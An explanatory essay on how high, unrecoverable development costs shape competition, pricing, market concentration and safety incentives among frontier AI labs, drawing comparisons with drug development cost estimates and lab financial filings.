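# How high fixed development costs shape competition and safety incentives among frontier AI labs

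## What are sunk development costs, and why compare AI labs with drug makers?

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops AI models at or near the highest current capability. Before it earns anything from a new model, it must pay for researchers, experiments and large amounts of computation on specialised chips. If the model falls short, or a rival releases a better one, the company cannot get that money back. Drug makers have worked under similar conditions for much longer. They spend most of a decade on a compound that will probably fail, but when one succeeds, each additional pill costs little to make.

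Economists have studied the drug business closely, partly because governments buy so many drugs and want to know what the high prices pay for. AI companies are young, and there is much less research of this kind on them. The drug research is therefore mainly useful as a source of hypotheses. Large unrecoverable costs might push labs into a race that only one can win, lead a lab to release a model before it is safe, or reduce the number of firms until the few left find it easier to agree on precautions. How well these hypotheses apply to AI depends on how similar the two kinds of spending are.

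### Fixed, sunk and marginal cost

A fixed cost does not depend on how much the firm later sells. A drug company pays the same for its trials whether ten thousand patients buy the drug or ten million. The marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, such as a pill or an answer from a model. A sunk cost is spending that the firm cannot recover whatever it does next. Many fixed costs are sunk, but a firm can recover some of them, for example by selling its office building. A drug company cannot recover what it spent on trials of a drug that did not work, and an AI lab cannot recover what it spent on electricity to train a model nobody wants.

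Sunk costs matter because a firm has no reason to count them in any later decision, including what price to charge. Suppose two firms each spend $1 billion to develop products that customers regard as identical. Each unit costs $2 to make, and customers will buy 100 million units in total at any price up to $22. A single firm would charge $22, earn $2 billion above its production costs, and make a $1 billion profit after development costs. If two firms both charge $22 and sell 50 million units each, they each earn $1 billion above production costs and break even.

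That price will not last, though. Either firm can drop to $21, take all the customers and collect $1.9 billion, while its rival collects nothing. The rival then cuts its price to $20, and the two keep undercutting each other. When both charge $12, each collects $500 million, which is only half its investment. They still keep cutting, because the $1 billion is already spent and a firm that refuses to sell collects nothing. Even at $3, a firm is better off selling than not selling. The price settles at about $2, which covers the cost of making each unit but none of the development cost.

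This is an extreme textbook case. Prices stay higher if the products differ, if switching is inconvenient, if neither firm can serve the whole market alone, or if the law keeps the second firm out. Anyone who expects the price war will not spend the first billion, so a firm that does spend it must be counting on something to keep the price up. Patents do much to keep drug prices up.

It is less clear for AI labs than for drug makers what would keep prices high enough to recover development costs. *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, an essay on the finances of AI labs, points out that a user can often change models by altering one setting. Other developers can also train a model on the outputs of a leading one, a technique called distillation, for a fraction of what the original cost. If the copy is nearly as good, competition should push the price towards the cost of the computing power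 needed to produce an answer. A lab that could not offer the lowest price would then have to keep its model better than its competitors' models. This argument depends on customers accepting the copy as a substitute. So far many seem not to, judging by estimates cited in the same essay that Anthropic keeps about 70% of its revenue after paying for compute.

### From laboratory to market

A drug starts as a compound that researchers test in the laboratory and on animals to answer basic questions about safety, according to *The Drug Development Process* from the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the results look good, the company asks the FDA for permission to test the drug on people, usually in the three phases described in the FDA's *Step 3* guide. In phase 1, researchers spend several months testing how much of the drug the body tolerates in 20 to 100 people, most of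 them healthy. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug for up to two years while researchers look for side effects and early signs that it works. In phase 3, researchers test the drug on 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years to see whether it has a real benefit. Because this phase is larger and longer, they can also catch rarer side effects. The company then submits everything to the FDA, whose reviewers approve or refuse the drug. Monitoring continues after approval, often with further trials that the industry calls phase 4.

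Developing a frontier model starts with experiments in which staff train small models to find out which data, designs and training methods are worth using on a large scale. In the main training run, thousands of chips then adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text and other data well. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks and kinds of behaviour. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific assessment, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training. The lab also tests the model for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes releasing a model in stages, first in a closed-off computing environment, then to the company's own staff under close monitoring, and finally to the public with protections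 against misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly divides safeguards among training, deployment and monitoring after deployment. The order is looser than it is for drugs, because testing can go on while training continues and a lab can train a released model further.

### The cost of one approved drug

Estimates of the cost of developing a new drug range from under $200 million to nearly $3 billion, partly because they count different things. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) builds its estimate in steps, which makes it a good place to start. It combines the cost per patient, taken from databases of actual trial contracts for 2000 to 2018, with typical numbers of patients and trials.

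A company spends an average of $172.7 million in cash on one successful drug, in 2018 dollars. More than half, $89 million, goes to phase 3 trials. Laboratory and animal work costs about $12 million.

Most drugs fail, however, so revenue from the successful ones has to cover the cost of the rest. Sertkaya and colleagues use success rates that give a compound entering laboratory and animal testing an 8.5% chance of reaching the market, so a company has to start about twelve to get one. To account for the failures, they divide the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug at that stage will reach the market. This raises the cost of laboratory and animal testing from $12 million to $139 million. The cost of Phase 3 rises much less, from $89 million to about $154 million, because a drug at that stage has a 58% chance. The total rises to $515.8 million.

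The last step is to add the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned on something else of similar risk between spending the money and the drug's approval. Sertkaya and colleagues set that return at 11% a year after inflation. On their timeline, the middle of the laboratory stage falls about eight and a half years before approval, long enough for a dollar to grow to roughly $2.50. The $139 million becomes about $353 million, and the total capitalised cost reaches $879.3 million.

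| Stage (millions of 2018 dollars) | Cash for one successful drug | With failures | With failures and cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 12 | 139 | 353 |
| Trial phases 1 to 3 | 117 | 312 | 466 |
| FDA review | 3 | 24 | 25 |
| Trials after approval | 41 | 41 | 35 |
| Total | 173 | 516 | 879 |

The cost of trials after approval is lower in the last column because the company pays for them after the date to which the other costs are carried forward.

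Cancer drugs show how much the adjustments can matter. A successful cancer drug has a cash cost of $84.7 million, about half the average for all drugs. But only 4.1% of candidates succeed and the trials take longer, so the capitalised cost is $1.2 billion. The capitalised cost is $379 million for drugs against infections and almost $1.8 billion for drugs for pain and anaesthesia. The capitalised average for all drugs is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of $417 million to $1.3 billion.

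Some critics object to counting the cost of capital because no company is ever billed for it. It makes up a large part of the total: 41% in the estimate above, and between 33% and 51% in four earlier studies compared in *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021). Whether to include it depends on the question. The cash spent on an abandoned drug is already lost, but a company deciding whether to start one should also count the return its money could earn elsewhere. That decision determines how many firms enter a market.

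The cost of waiting is probably much smaller for AI. If a lab starts selling a model a year after the average dollar of spending on it, the same formula at 11% adds about 12% to the cost. At 22%, to allow for a riskier business, it adds about 25%. The cost of failure is more closely comparable, because labs also pay for experiments and training runs that never lead to a product. An estimate of a model's cost that counts only the final training run leaves these out, much as the $172.7 million leaves out the drugs that failed.

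A second recent estimate starts from company accounts. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, compared the research spending that 268 publicly traded drug companies reported between 2014 and 2019 with the number of patient-months in their trials (one patient enrolled for one month is one patient-month). Each additional patient-month was associated with about $6,500 of spending. They then used the trials behind 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019 to estimate each drug's development cost. Including failures and the cost of capital, the median was $708 million and the mean $1.31 billion.

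The mean is so much higher because a few drugs cost far more than the rest. A quarter of the 38 cost less than $247 million and a quarter more than $1.42 billion. Removing only two drugs, a cancer drug tested for many uses at once and an osteoporosis drug with unusually large trials, lowers the mean to $950 million but changes the median by less than 10%. Mulcahy and colleagues suggest that the median may better describe the typical case in policy debates. That seems right for the typical project, but the industry as a whole has to recover the mean multiplied by the number of drugs, and a company with many projects will end up paying for some of the expensive ones.

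The $879 million from Sertkaya and colleagues is also a mean, so the right comparison is the $1.31 billion mean from Mulcahy and colleagues. The remaining gap comes at least partly from what each team counts. Mulcahy and colleagues include everything that companies report as research spending, including overheads, early research and trials of a drug for uses that the FDA had not approved. Their 8.1% annual cost of capital narrows the gap, since at 11% their mean would be $1.51 billion. Spending on trials is fixed in the sense that matters for competition, because it does not depend on how many people later buy the drug. Mulcahy and colleagues call it "variable" because it rises with the number of patients enrolled.

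Both estimates are well below the one that dominated the debate for years. In *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) estimated the cost of an approved drug at $1.395 billion including failures, and $2.558 billion including both failures and the cost of capital, in 2013 dollars. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* restates these figures as $1.5 billion and $2.8 billion in 2018 dollars, about three times the estimates of Sertkaya and colleagues.

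Success rates can explain very little of the difference, though Sertkaya and colleagues mention them, along with the length of the trial phases, as a possible reason. In the older study, by DiMasi and colleagues, 11.83% of drugs that enter human trials win approval, and the rates in the newer study multiply out to 12.5%. The cost of capital is also nearly the same, at 10.5% and 11%. The cost of taking one drug through all three trial phases differs far more, at $339 million in the older study and $117 million in the newer one.

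The older figure comes from a confidential survey of ten companies about 106 drugs they had developed themselves. Five of the companies were among the ten largest in the industry. Large firms may well run more expensive trials than the contract databases suggest. They may also have some interest in a high estimate, and outsiders cannot check it because the data belong to the companies. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which produced the estimate, gets part of its funding from the industry, although DiMasi and colleagues report no outside funding for this study.

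Other researchers have criticized the Tufts figures more strongly. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* lists the objections, including that companies chose whether to take part and that the estimates ignore tax savings. Light and Warburton argued that the 2003 estimate was 18 times too high. Prasad and Mailankody studied cancer drugs from companies with no other drug on the market and estimated $757 million. DiMasi replied that those companies had succeeded more often than usual. That is a fair point, because a sample of firms that got a drug approved leaves out most of the failures.

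Still, the estimates tend to vary with the data used and the companies studied. In a review funded by the European drug industry's federation, Simoens and Huys found estimates from $944 million to $2.826 billion in 2019 prices, with the two academic studies that used public accounts at the lower end. Consultants who follow the largest companies get high estimates. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* gives $2.67 billion for 2025, more than double its figure for 2010.

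The estimates are also less independent than they look. Hardly anyone has data on what companies spend on a particular compound before human trials, so Sertkaya and colleagues borrowed the ratio of early to clinical spending from DiMasi and colleagues. Two-fifths of their final total depends on that ratio. Tufts CSDD is preparing a new survey that adds small firms. Until better data arrive, $1 billion per approved drug, including the cost of failures and capital, is a reasonable round number for a comparison with AI, though the true figure could be half that or more than double.

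### Where the comparison holds and where it is weak

In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, mxschons (2024), a physician who has worked in clinical trials, notes that both industries spend upwards of $100 million on developing products that can bring great benefits and severe risks. The basic economic comparison is sound. In both industries, the large expense comes before the first sale, a rival can supply a near-copy for much less than the original cost, and a defective product can hurt the people who use it. However, a model needs computing power for every answer, so each additional answer still costs something, though little compared with development.

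*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* estimates that quality and safety measures take 50 to 90% of a drug's development costs, while AI companies spend a low single-digit percentage on them. The contrast is probably real, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. The drug figure includes the cost of abandoned candidates and of trials that also test whether a drug works, which a company would want to know even if it didn't care about safety. The AI figure is based on what unnamed insiders said in or before 2024.

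Drug companies do much of their spending because a regulator requires it. They cannot sell a drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and they cannot relax the FDA's rules. No US agency has to approve an AI model before its release, so labs set their own conditions and can relax them under commercial pressure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the company measured its model Astra against a danger threshold it had written itself. In November, OpenAI began letting outside groups it had invited, such as METR and Apollo Research, examine its models and safeguards from within, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that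 rewards a model for good results. It describes full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, as an aspiration.

A drug maker also has longer to earn back its development costs. A patent keeps copies of a drug off the market for years, and the drug does not become worse when a newer one appears, so the $879 million buys a product the company can sell for a long time. An AI lab has no comparable protection for what a model can do, and customers may leave as soon as something better comes out. The lab has to keep paying for new models to hold its place, so its development spending behaves more like a recurring cost, even though it does not depend on how much the lab sells.

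Drugs and AI also differ in whom they harm. Drugs mostly harm the patients who take them, although overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people too. With AI, harm to outsiders is a central worry. OpenAI placed Astra in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. When a drug harms patients, they can sue the maker and doctors can stop prescribing it, so the maker stands to lose the sales it needs to recoup its investment. But if a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have been the lab's customer, and the lab may lose no sales.

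## How much of a frontier lab's spending is fixed and sunk?

A frontier lab's largest expense is compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity it uses to train models and run them for customers. Some of the best public data comes from Anthropic. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the document a US company must publish before it can sell shares on a stock exchange, and on November 2 it added unaudited third-quarter results.

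Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). That was 58% of revenue, up from 48% the quarter before. Staff cost $1.7 billion, including $1.1 billion in stock. Anthropic also booked a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme matching employees' charitable donations. Other expenses came to about $3.9 billion, and the operating loss was $567 million.

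The same filing contains a much larger loss of $23.3 billion. Of this, $21.9 billion is a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, those future shares became worth more, and the company had to record the increase as an expense without paying anything out. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, mistakenly blamed the loss largely on computing costs. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion on paper, but its operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The operating figures, rather than the net loss, reflect what it costs to develop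 and run models.

The journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's leaked results for 2025, and TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) summarises them. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $19.18 billion on research and development alone. More than half of that spending, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft. The cost of revenue, probably mostly for running the models for users, was $7.5 billion, and sales and marketing cost another $5.73 billion. The operating loss was $20.92 billion.

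Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling every year and OpenAI's has been tripling, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending that much about every four days. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

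### Research and serving customers

Competition depends on how much of its money a lab must spend before it has anything to sell. Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 spending of Anthropic and two much smaller companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic rest on press reports from late 2025, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

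| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and everything else | 30% | 43% | 38% |

Z.ai spent twenty times as much on compute for developing models as on compute for running them for customers. Anthropic's research share is the lowest of the three labs, as one would expect of a lab with more customers, but it rose in 2026. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, down from about 40% in 2025. Revenue in those six months was already more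 than triple that of all of 2025. Research spending is a fixed cost, but a lab chooses how much to spend, and Anthropic has chosen to spend more as its sales have grown.

### What a lab can get back

The cost of a final training run is fixed and sunk. A disappointing model may still have some use, because the lab can train it further or train a smaller one on its outputs.

Research experiments are fixed and sunk too, although what the staff learn from them can help with later models. Neither the leaked OpenAI figures nor Epoch AI's breakdown separates experiments from final runs, so it is hard to tell how much a failed final run would cost. If experiments make up most of the research bill, the lab could correct the mistake and try again for a fraction of the total. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes telling the public more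 about how the company allocates its compute, which may eventually make this easier to estimate.

Salaries don't rise directly with sales either, but a lab can cut them fairly quickly by laying people off. They are also a much smaller expense than compute. Excluding stock, Anthropic's staff cost about $0.6 billion in the third quarter, a sixteenth of its compute bill.

Chips and data centers require much more money up front. A typical data center that draws one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion to build and equip and only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Unlike a training run, however, a data center can be put to another use. The lab can switch the chips from training to serving customers, or the owner can lease them to another company. Other companies should want them, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to uses other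 than frontier AI.

How much the owner would recover depends on why the chips are for sale. If one lab fails because its models are poor, its rivals may want its chips. If demand for AI falls everywhere, all the labs will have too many chips, and the price could collapse. Lenders seem to have considered this risk. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are funding a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults, as Dina reported. The lenders would have little need for Broadcom's promise if they were confident they could recover their money by seizing and selling the chips.

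Serving customers is the variable part of a lab's spending, because every answer takes chip time. OpenAI's cost of revenue was 57 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025. For Anthropic, Downing's figures imply less than 19 cents in the first half of 2026, though that figure counts only compute, and the two companies may classify their costs differently.

Long-term contracts can turn this variable cost into a fixed one. Some of Anthropic's contracts have take-or-pay terms, which can oblige it to pay for capacity it doesn't use. Once a lab has signed such a contract, an extra answer from an idle chip costs it almost nothing, so it is better off selling that answer very cheaply than leaving the chip idle. In a price war, two labs with similar models and too much reserved capacity could therefore cut prices below the normal cost of computing an answer.

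In late 2026 Anthropic has been short of compute, so chips used to serve customers can't be used for experiments. The danger of a price war would come later, if new capacity arrived without enough customers to use it.

### Money spent and money promised

Anthropic has spent far less than it has promised to spend. Its compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2026 was $18.8 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), citing the amended filing, reports purchase commitments and leases of $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. About half of this is due before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from September 30, 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue.

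The total overstates Anthropic's firm commitments. About $213.8 billion of it is for arrangements with termination rights or that won't begin until certain conditions are met, which leaves roughly $680 billion. But Anthropic expects that contracts without a fixed price could cost it another $150 billion to $175 billion.

A firm should ignore sunk costs when it makes a decision, but it should ignore unavoidable future payments only if it can make them under every plan it is considering. Suppose a lab has $4 billion in the bank and owes $10 billion next year whatever it does. If it releases its new model in January, it will earn $8 billion next year after its other costs, which is enough to pay. If it waits until summer, it will earn $5 billion and be $1 billion short.

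If the lab had already paid the $10 billion and still had $4 billion left, waiting would cost it $3 billion in income, which it might well accept to do more testing. If it still owes the $10 billion, releasing the model in January leaves it with $2 billion, while waiting leaves it $1 billion short, and it defaults unless someone lends it the difference. Owing the $10 billion can therefore push the lab to release sooner than it would if it had already paid.

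Anthropic isn't close to that point. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what it owes over the following year. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Hutcheson (2026) writes in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that financing is also unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

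The later years look harder. The commitments through 2030 average about $105 billion a year. If compute kept taking 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $180 billion a year in revenue to cover them, compared with $68 billion at the third quarter's rate. Three more quarters of 47% growth would be enough, but growth had been 144% the quarter before, so it is hard to know what rate to assume. The payments are also unlikely to be spread evenly.

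Anthropic's customers have made few long-term commitments of their own. The company warned investors that much of its revenue "is not subject to long-term contractual commitments" (quoted by Rubio-Licht). At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and its five largest customers had accounted for about a quarter of its revenue for the year so far. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warned that the mismatch between the company's compute commitments and its contracted revenue could squeeze its margins if demand slowed.

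A lab can reduce this risk by renting compute at short notice, but at a higher price. Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, and told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. It gave this extra cost as one of the two main reasons for its operating loss.

Anthropic's earlier caution may have contributed to the shortage. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some companies "pull the risk dial too far". taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reads this as a criticism of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and argues that Altman was right and that Anthropic underestimated how fast demand would grow. That judgement may look different if demand slows. Still, Anthropic has now signed up for an enormous amount of long-term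 capacity, which it plans to use to replace expensive short-term capacity. When demand is growing this fast, a lab that delays long-term commitments pays more for compute than a rival that committed early, and it may have less of it.

### Can every model make money while the company loses it?

Defenders of the labs' finances argue that each model earns back what it cost to develop, and that the labs run operating losses only because they are already paying for much more expensive successors.

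Suppose a lab spends $1 billion developing model A. The next year, A brings in $3 billion and costs $1 billion to run, which leaves $2 billion, twice its development cost. That same year, the lab spends $4 billion developing model B. A year later, B brings in $12 billion and costs $4 billion to run, so it also returns twice its development cost. The lab spends $16 billion that year developing model C.

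| Billions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from the current model, after running it | 0 | 2 (A) | 8 (B) |
| Spending on the next model | 1 (A) | 4 (B) | 16 (C) |
| Company's result for the year | −1 | −2 | −8 |

Both models on sale have been a success, yet the company loses more money every year. More generally, let *m* be the income a model earns per dollar of development, after the cost of running it, and let *g* be the factor by which development spending grows from one model to the next. If the current model cost *D* to develop, the lab earns *mD* this year and spends *gD* on the next model, so its profit is (*m* − *g*)*D*. A model pays for itself if *m* is greater than 1, but the company makes a profit only if *m* is greater than *g*. In the example, *m* is 2 and *g* is 4, so the lab could break even at once by doubling its development spending for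 the next model instead of quadrupling it.

By a rough measure based on its accounts, OpenAI's models did not earn back their development costs within a year. The measure treats one year's development spending as the cost of a generation of models, and the next year's gross profit as what those models earned. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024. In 2025 its gross profit, which is calculated before sales and marketing costs, was $5.57 billion, or 71 cents for each dollar of the previous year's development spending.

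OpenAI may have come closer since then to covering its research and development spending. Its revenue was running at over $40 billion a year by August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If it still kept 43 cents of each dollar after the cost of revenue, a year at that rate would leave about $17 billion, not far below the $19.18 billion it spent on research and development in 2025.

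Anthropic does better, and its results fit the pattern that the labs' defenders describe. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion and spent less than $3 billion on compute for customers and about $8 billion on everything other than compute. That left over $5 billion, more than the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates it spent on research compute in all of 2025. It still made an operating loss of $693 million, because it also spent about $6 billion on compute that did not serve customers.

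The test is crude, because some of that $6 billion went into models that were already on sale by June, and a model may keep earning income into a second year. It also treats spending on the next model as optional, when part of it is a recurring cost of keeping current customers.

Another weakness is that the latest bet is always the largest. By the end of year 3, the lab in the example has spent $21 billion, $16 billion of it on model C. If C returns only $8 billion, the lab has lost $3 billion over the three models, even though the other two doubled its money. A large drug company expects most of its compounds to fail, but it develops many at once, and the next one needn't cost four times as much as the last. A lab whose spending quadruples with each model can't rely on past successes to cover one big failure, so it has a strong reason to make sure the newest model sells.

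### A drug and a frontier model compared

The drug figures in this table come from Sertkaya and colleagues. The AI figures are less exact, because labs rarely publish the cost of a single model and nobody has a success rate for models like the one for drugs. A lab can nearly always release something, so the more likely failure is a model that works but earns too little because a competitor's is better or cheaper.

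| | New drug | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of outlay | $173 million in cash for one successful drug; $879 million with failures and the cost of capital | Rarely public for one model; Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute for all its models in 2025 |
| Chance of failure | 91.5% for a compound entering laboratory and animal tests; 42% for a drug entering phase 3 | Unknown; the main risk is that a rival's model is better or cheaper |
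| Time to launch | Most of a decade | Probably about a year or less |
| Marginal cost | Usually very low for a pill | Chip time for every answer; average cost per dollar of revenue was 57 cents at OpenAI in 2025 and under 19 cents at Anthropic in the first half of 2026 |
| Resale value | None for money spent on trials, though a company can sell the rights to a promising compound | None for a training run; chips and data centers keep some value, but much less if the whole industry is in a slump |

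## Do high development costs leave room for only one lab?

Several AI labs can survive in a market that one lab could supply more cheaply, as long as each earns enough to pay for its own development. If four labs each develop a similar model, they spend about four times as much on development as a single lab serving the same customers would. This duplication is the usual reason for expecting one company to end up with the whole market, but it is a good argument only for the claim that one lab would be cheapest.

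### The natural monopoly test

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write this condition as C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C(Q) is the cost of producing quantity Q, and Q₁ and Q₂ are any two quantities that add up to Q.

Suppose each firm pays a fixed cost F and then c for every unit. One firm can supply the market's total quantity Q for F + cQ, while two firms need 2F + cQ because both pay the fixed cost. One firm is therefore cheaper by F, whether F is $10 billion or $10,000. Taken literally, this cost test would classify many ordinary products as natural monopolies. McNish (2026) argues that legal scholars have made the opposite mistake, treating natural monopoly as purely theoretical, and proposes a five-part test for deciding which products to regulate.

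The condition can fail if unit costs rise. In Goldstein and Salib's example, once a ping-pong ball factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build another factory as cheaply as the first firm could. This example doesn't carry over well to AI, because a lab that runs out of capacity can copy its model onto more chips without training it again. A second lab would have to pay for both the chips and a model. So if customers regard the models as interchangeable, AI meets the condition.

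### How many firms can cover their costs

A simple model of competition gives a rough idea of how many firms will enter. Suppose customers spend a total of S on the product whatever its price. Each of N identical firms decides how many units to make, and the price adjusts until all the units sell. If the firms make Q units in total, the price is S/Q.

A firm that sells one more unit earns the market price for it but lowers the price of everything else it sells. With N equal firms, that loss is 1/N of the price *p*, so the extra unit adds only *p*(1 − 1/N) to the firm's revenue. Each firm expands output until this equals the unit cost *c*. The price is therefore *c* × N/(N − 1), which is twice the unit cost with two firms and a third above it with four.

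Each firm takes in S/N. Production uses up a fraction (N − 1)/N of that and leaves 1/N, so the firm has S/N² to put towards its fixed cost. Firms keep entering as long as S/N² is at least F. Entry therefore stops near N = √(S/F), rounded down. (The formula needs at least two firms, since a single firm facing customers who spend a fixed sum would raise its price without limit.)

Suppose total sales are S = $160 billion a year and each firm's development cost is F = $10 billion. With four firms, each sells $40 billion and spends $30 billion on production, leaving $10 billion, just enough to cover development. With five, each would have only $6.4 billion left after production. If development instead costs $40 billion, two firms can break even, each selling $80 billion and spending half of that on production. With three, each would have about $17.8 billion left, less than half the cost of development.

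Quadrupling the development cost has halved the number of firms. By the same formula, the market must quadruple to support twice as many, because each new firm takes customers from the others and lowers the price.

Fiercer price competition leaves room for even fewer firms. In the price war described earlier, neither firm recovered its investment. A firm that expects this will stay out, leaving only one. Low prices today are therefore poor evidence that a market will have many firms later. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that in late 2024 many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Labs cannot fund new models from sales at such prices, so some would eventually have had to give up if prices had stayed that low.

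### When firms choose how much to spend

So far F has been a given number, like the price of a bottling plant. But a firm can spend more on development to make a better product, and its rivals then have to match it or lose customers. The economist John Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), and showed that it can keep the number of firms small however large the market becomes.

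To see why, suppose customers buy whichever product offers the most quality per dollar, and that making a product 1% better raises its development cost by β%. In Sutton's version of the model above, a firm that improves its product by 1% while its N − 1 rivals stand still gains 1% of 2S(N − 1)²/N³. The improvement costs it 1% of βF. Firms keep improving their products until the two are equal, so βF = 2S(N − 1)²/N³. Entry still continues until each firm only just covers its costs, so F = S/N². Putting the second equation into the first gives

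(N − 1)²/N = β/2.

The number of firms the market has room for does not depend on its size, S. If β is 4.5, there is room for four firms whether customers spend $160 billion or $640 billion.

| | Customer spending, S ($ billion) | Development cost per firm ($ billion) | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development cost is given | 160 | 10 | 4 |
| | 640 | 10 | 8 |
| Firms choose it (β = 4.5) | 160 | 10 | 4 |
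| | 640 | 40 | 4 |

When the market quadruples, the same four firms each spend four times as much. Customers may well gain, since the product improves. The number of firms depends on how much extra spending improves quality. If β is 1, so that doubling the budget doubles the quality, only two firms survive.

For AI, β could be quite high. Goldstein and Salib point out that a model's performance rises only slowly with the computing power used to train it, and that doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. Even if doubling quality cost only 100 times as much, β would be about 6.6, which leaves room for five labs. But customers may not value performance the way benchmarks score it. A company that wants to leave an AI agent working overnight might pay far more for one that fails 1% of the time than for one that fails 2%. If small improvements win most of the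 customers, β measured by what customers value is lower, and there is room for fewer labs.

### Separate markets in drugs and in AI

The drug industry spends heavily on research, yet it has many companies. The study by Mulcahy and colleagues used the accounts of 268 of them, and it included only publicly traded ones. Matraves (1999), in *Market Structure, R&D and Advertising in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, found that endogenous sunk costs play a crucial role in shaping the global industry. If so, something must keep those costs from reducing the industry to a handful of firms.

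The likely explanation is that the drug industry is many separate markets. The best drug for high blood pressure wins no customers among people with arthritis, and most of what a company spends on testing it doesn't help the company develop an arthritis drug. Suppose customers spend $160 billion on drugs, divided equally among ten diseases, and a drug costs $4 billion to develop. Each $16 billion market then has room for two firms, according to the free-entry formula. If every firm works on a single disease, the industry has twenty firms, each with 5% of total sales, but only two sell drugs for any one disease.

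Sutton's *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) builds a theory around such submarkets. He used a number called alpha to measure how far an industry's technology favours concentration. *Technological concentrations*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, describes alpha as the extent to which a firm can benefit from its research spending. When a market consists of many submarkets, a firm that outspends everyone in one of them captures only a small part of the whole market, so alpha is low.

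Sutton also assumed that a firm entering a submarket behaves the same way whatever it has done in the others. That is a reasonable simplification for drugs, though a company with several cancer drugs surely knows something useful about developing the next. It describes general-purpose AI poorly, because a lab with a good general model has already paid for most of what it needs to offer a coding or legal assistant. A newcomer that wants to sell only the coding assistant must first develop a general model or get one from someone else.

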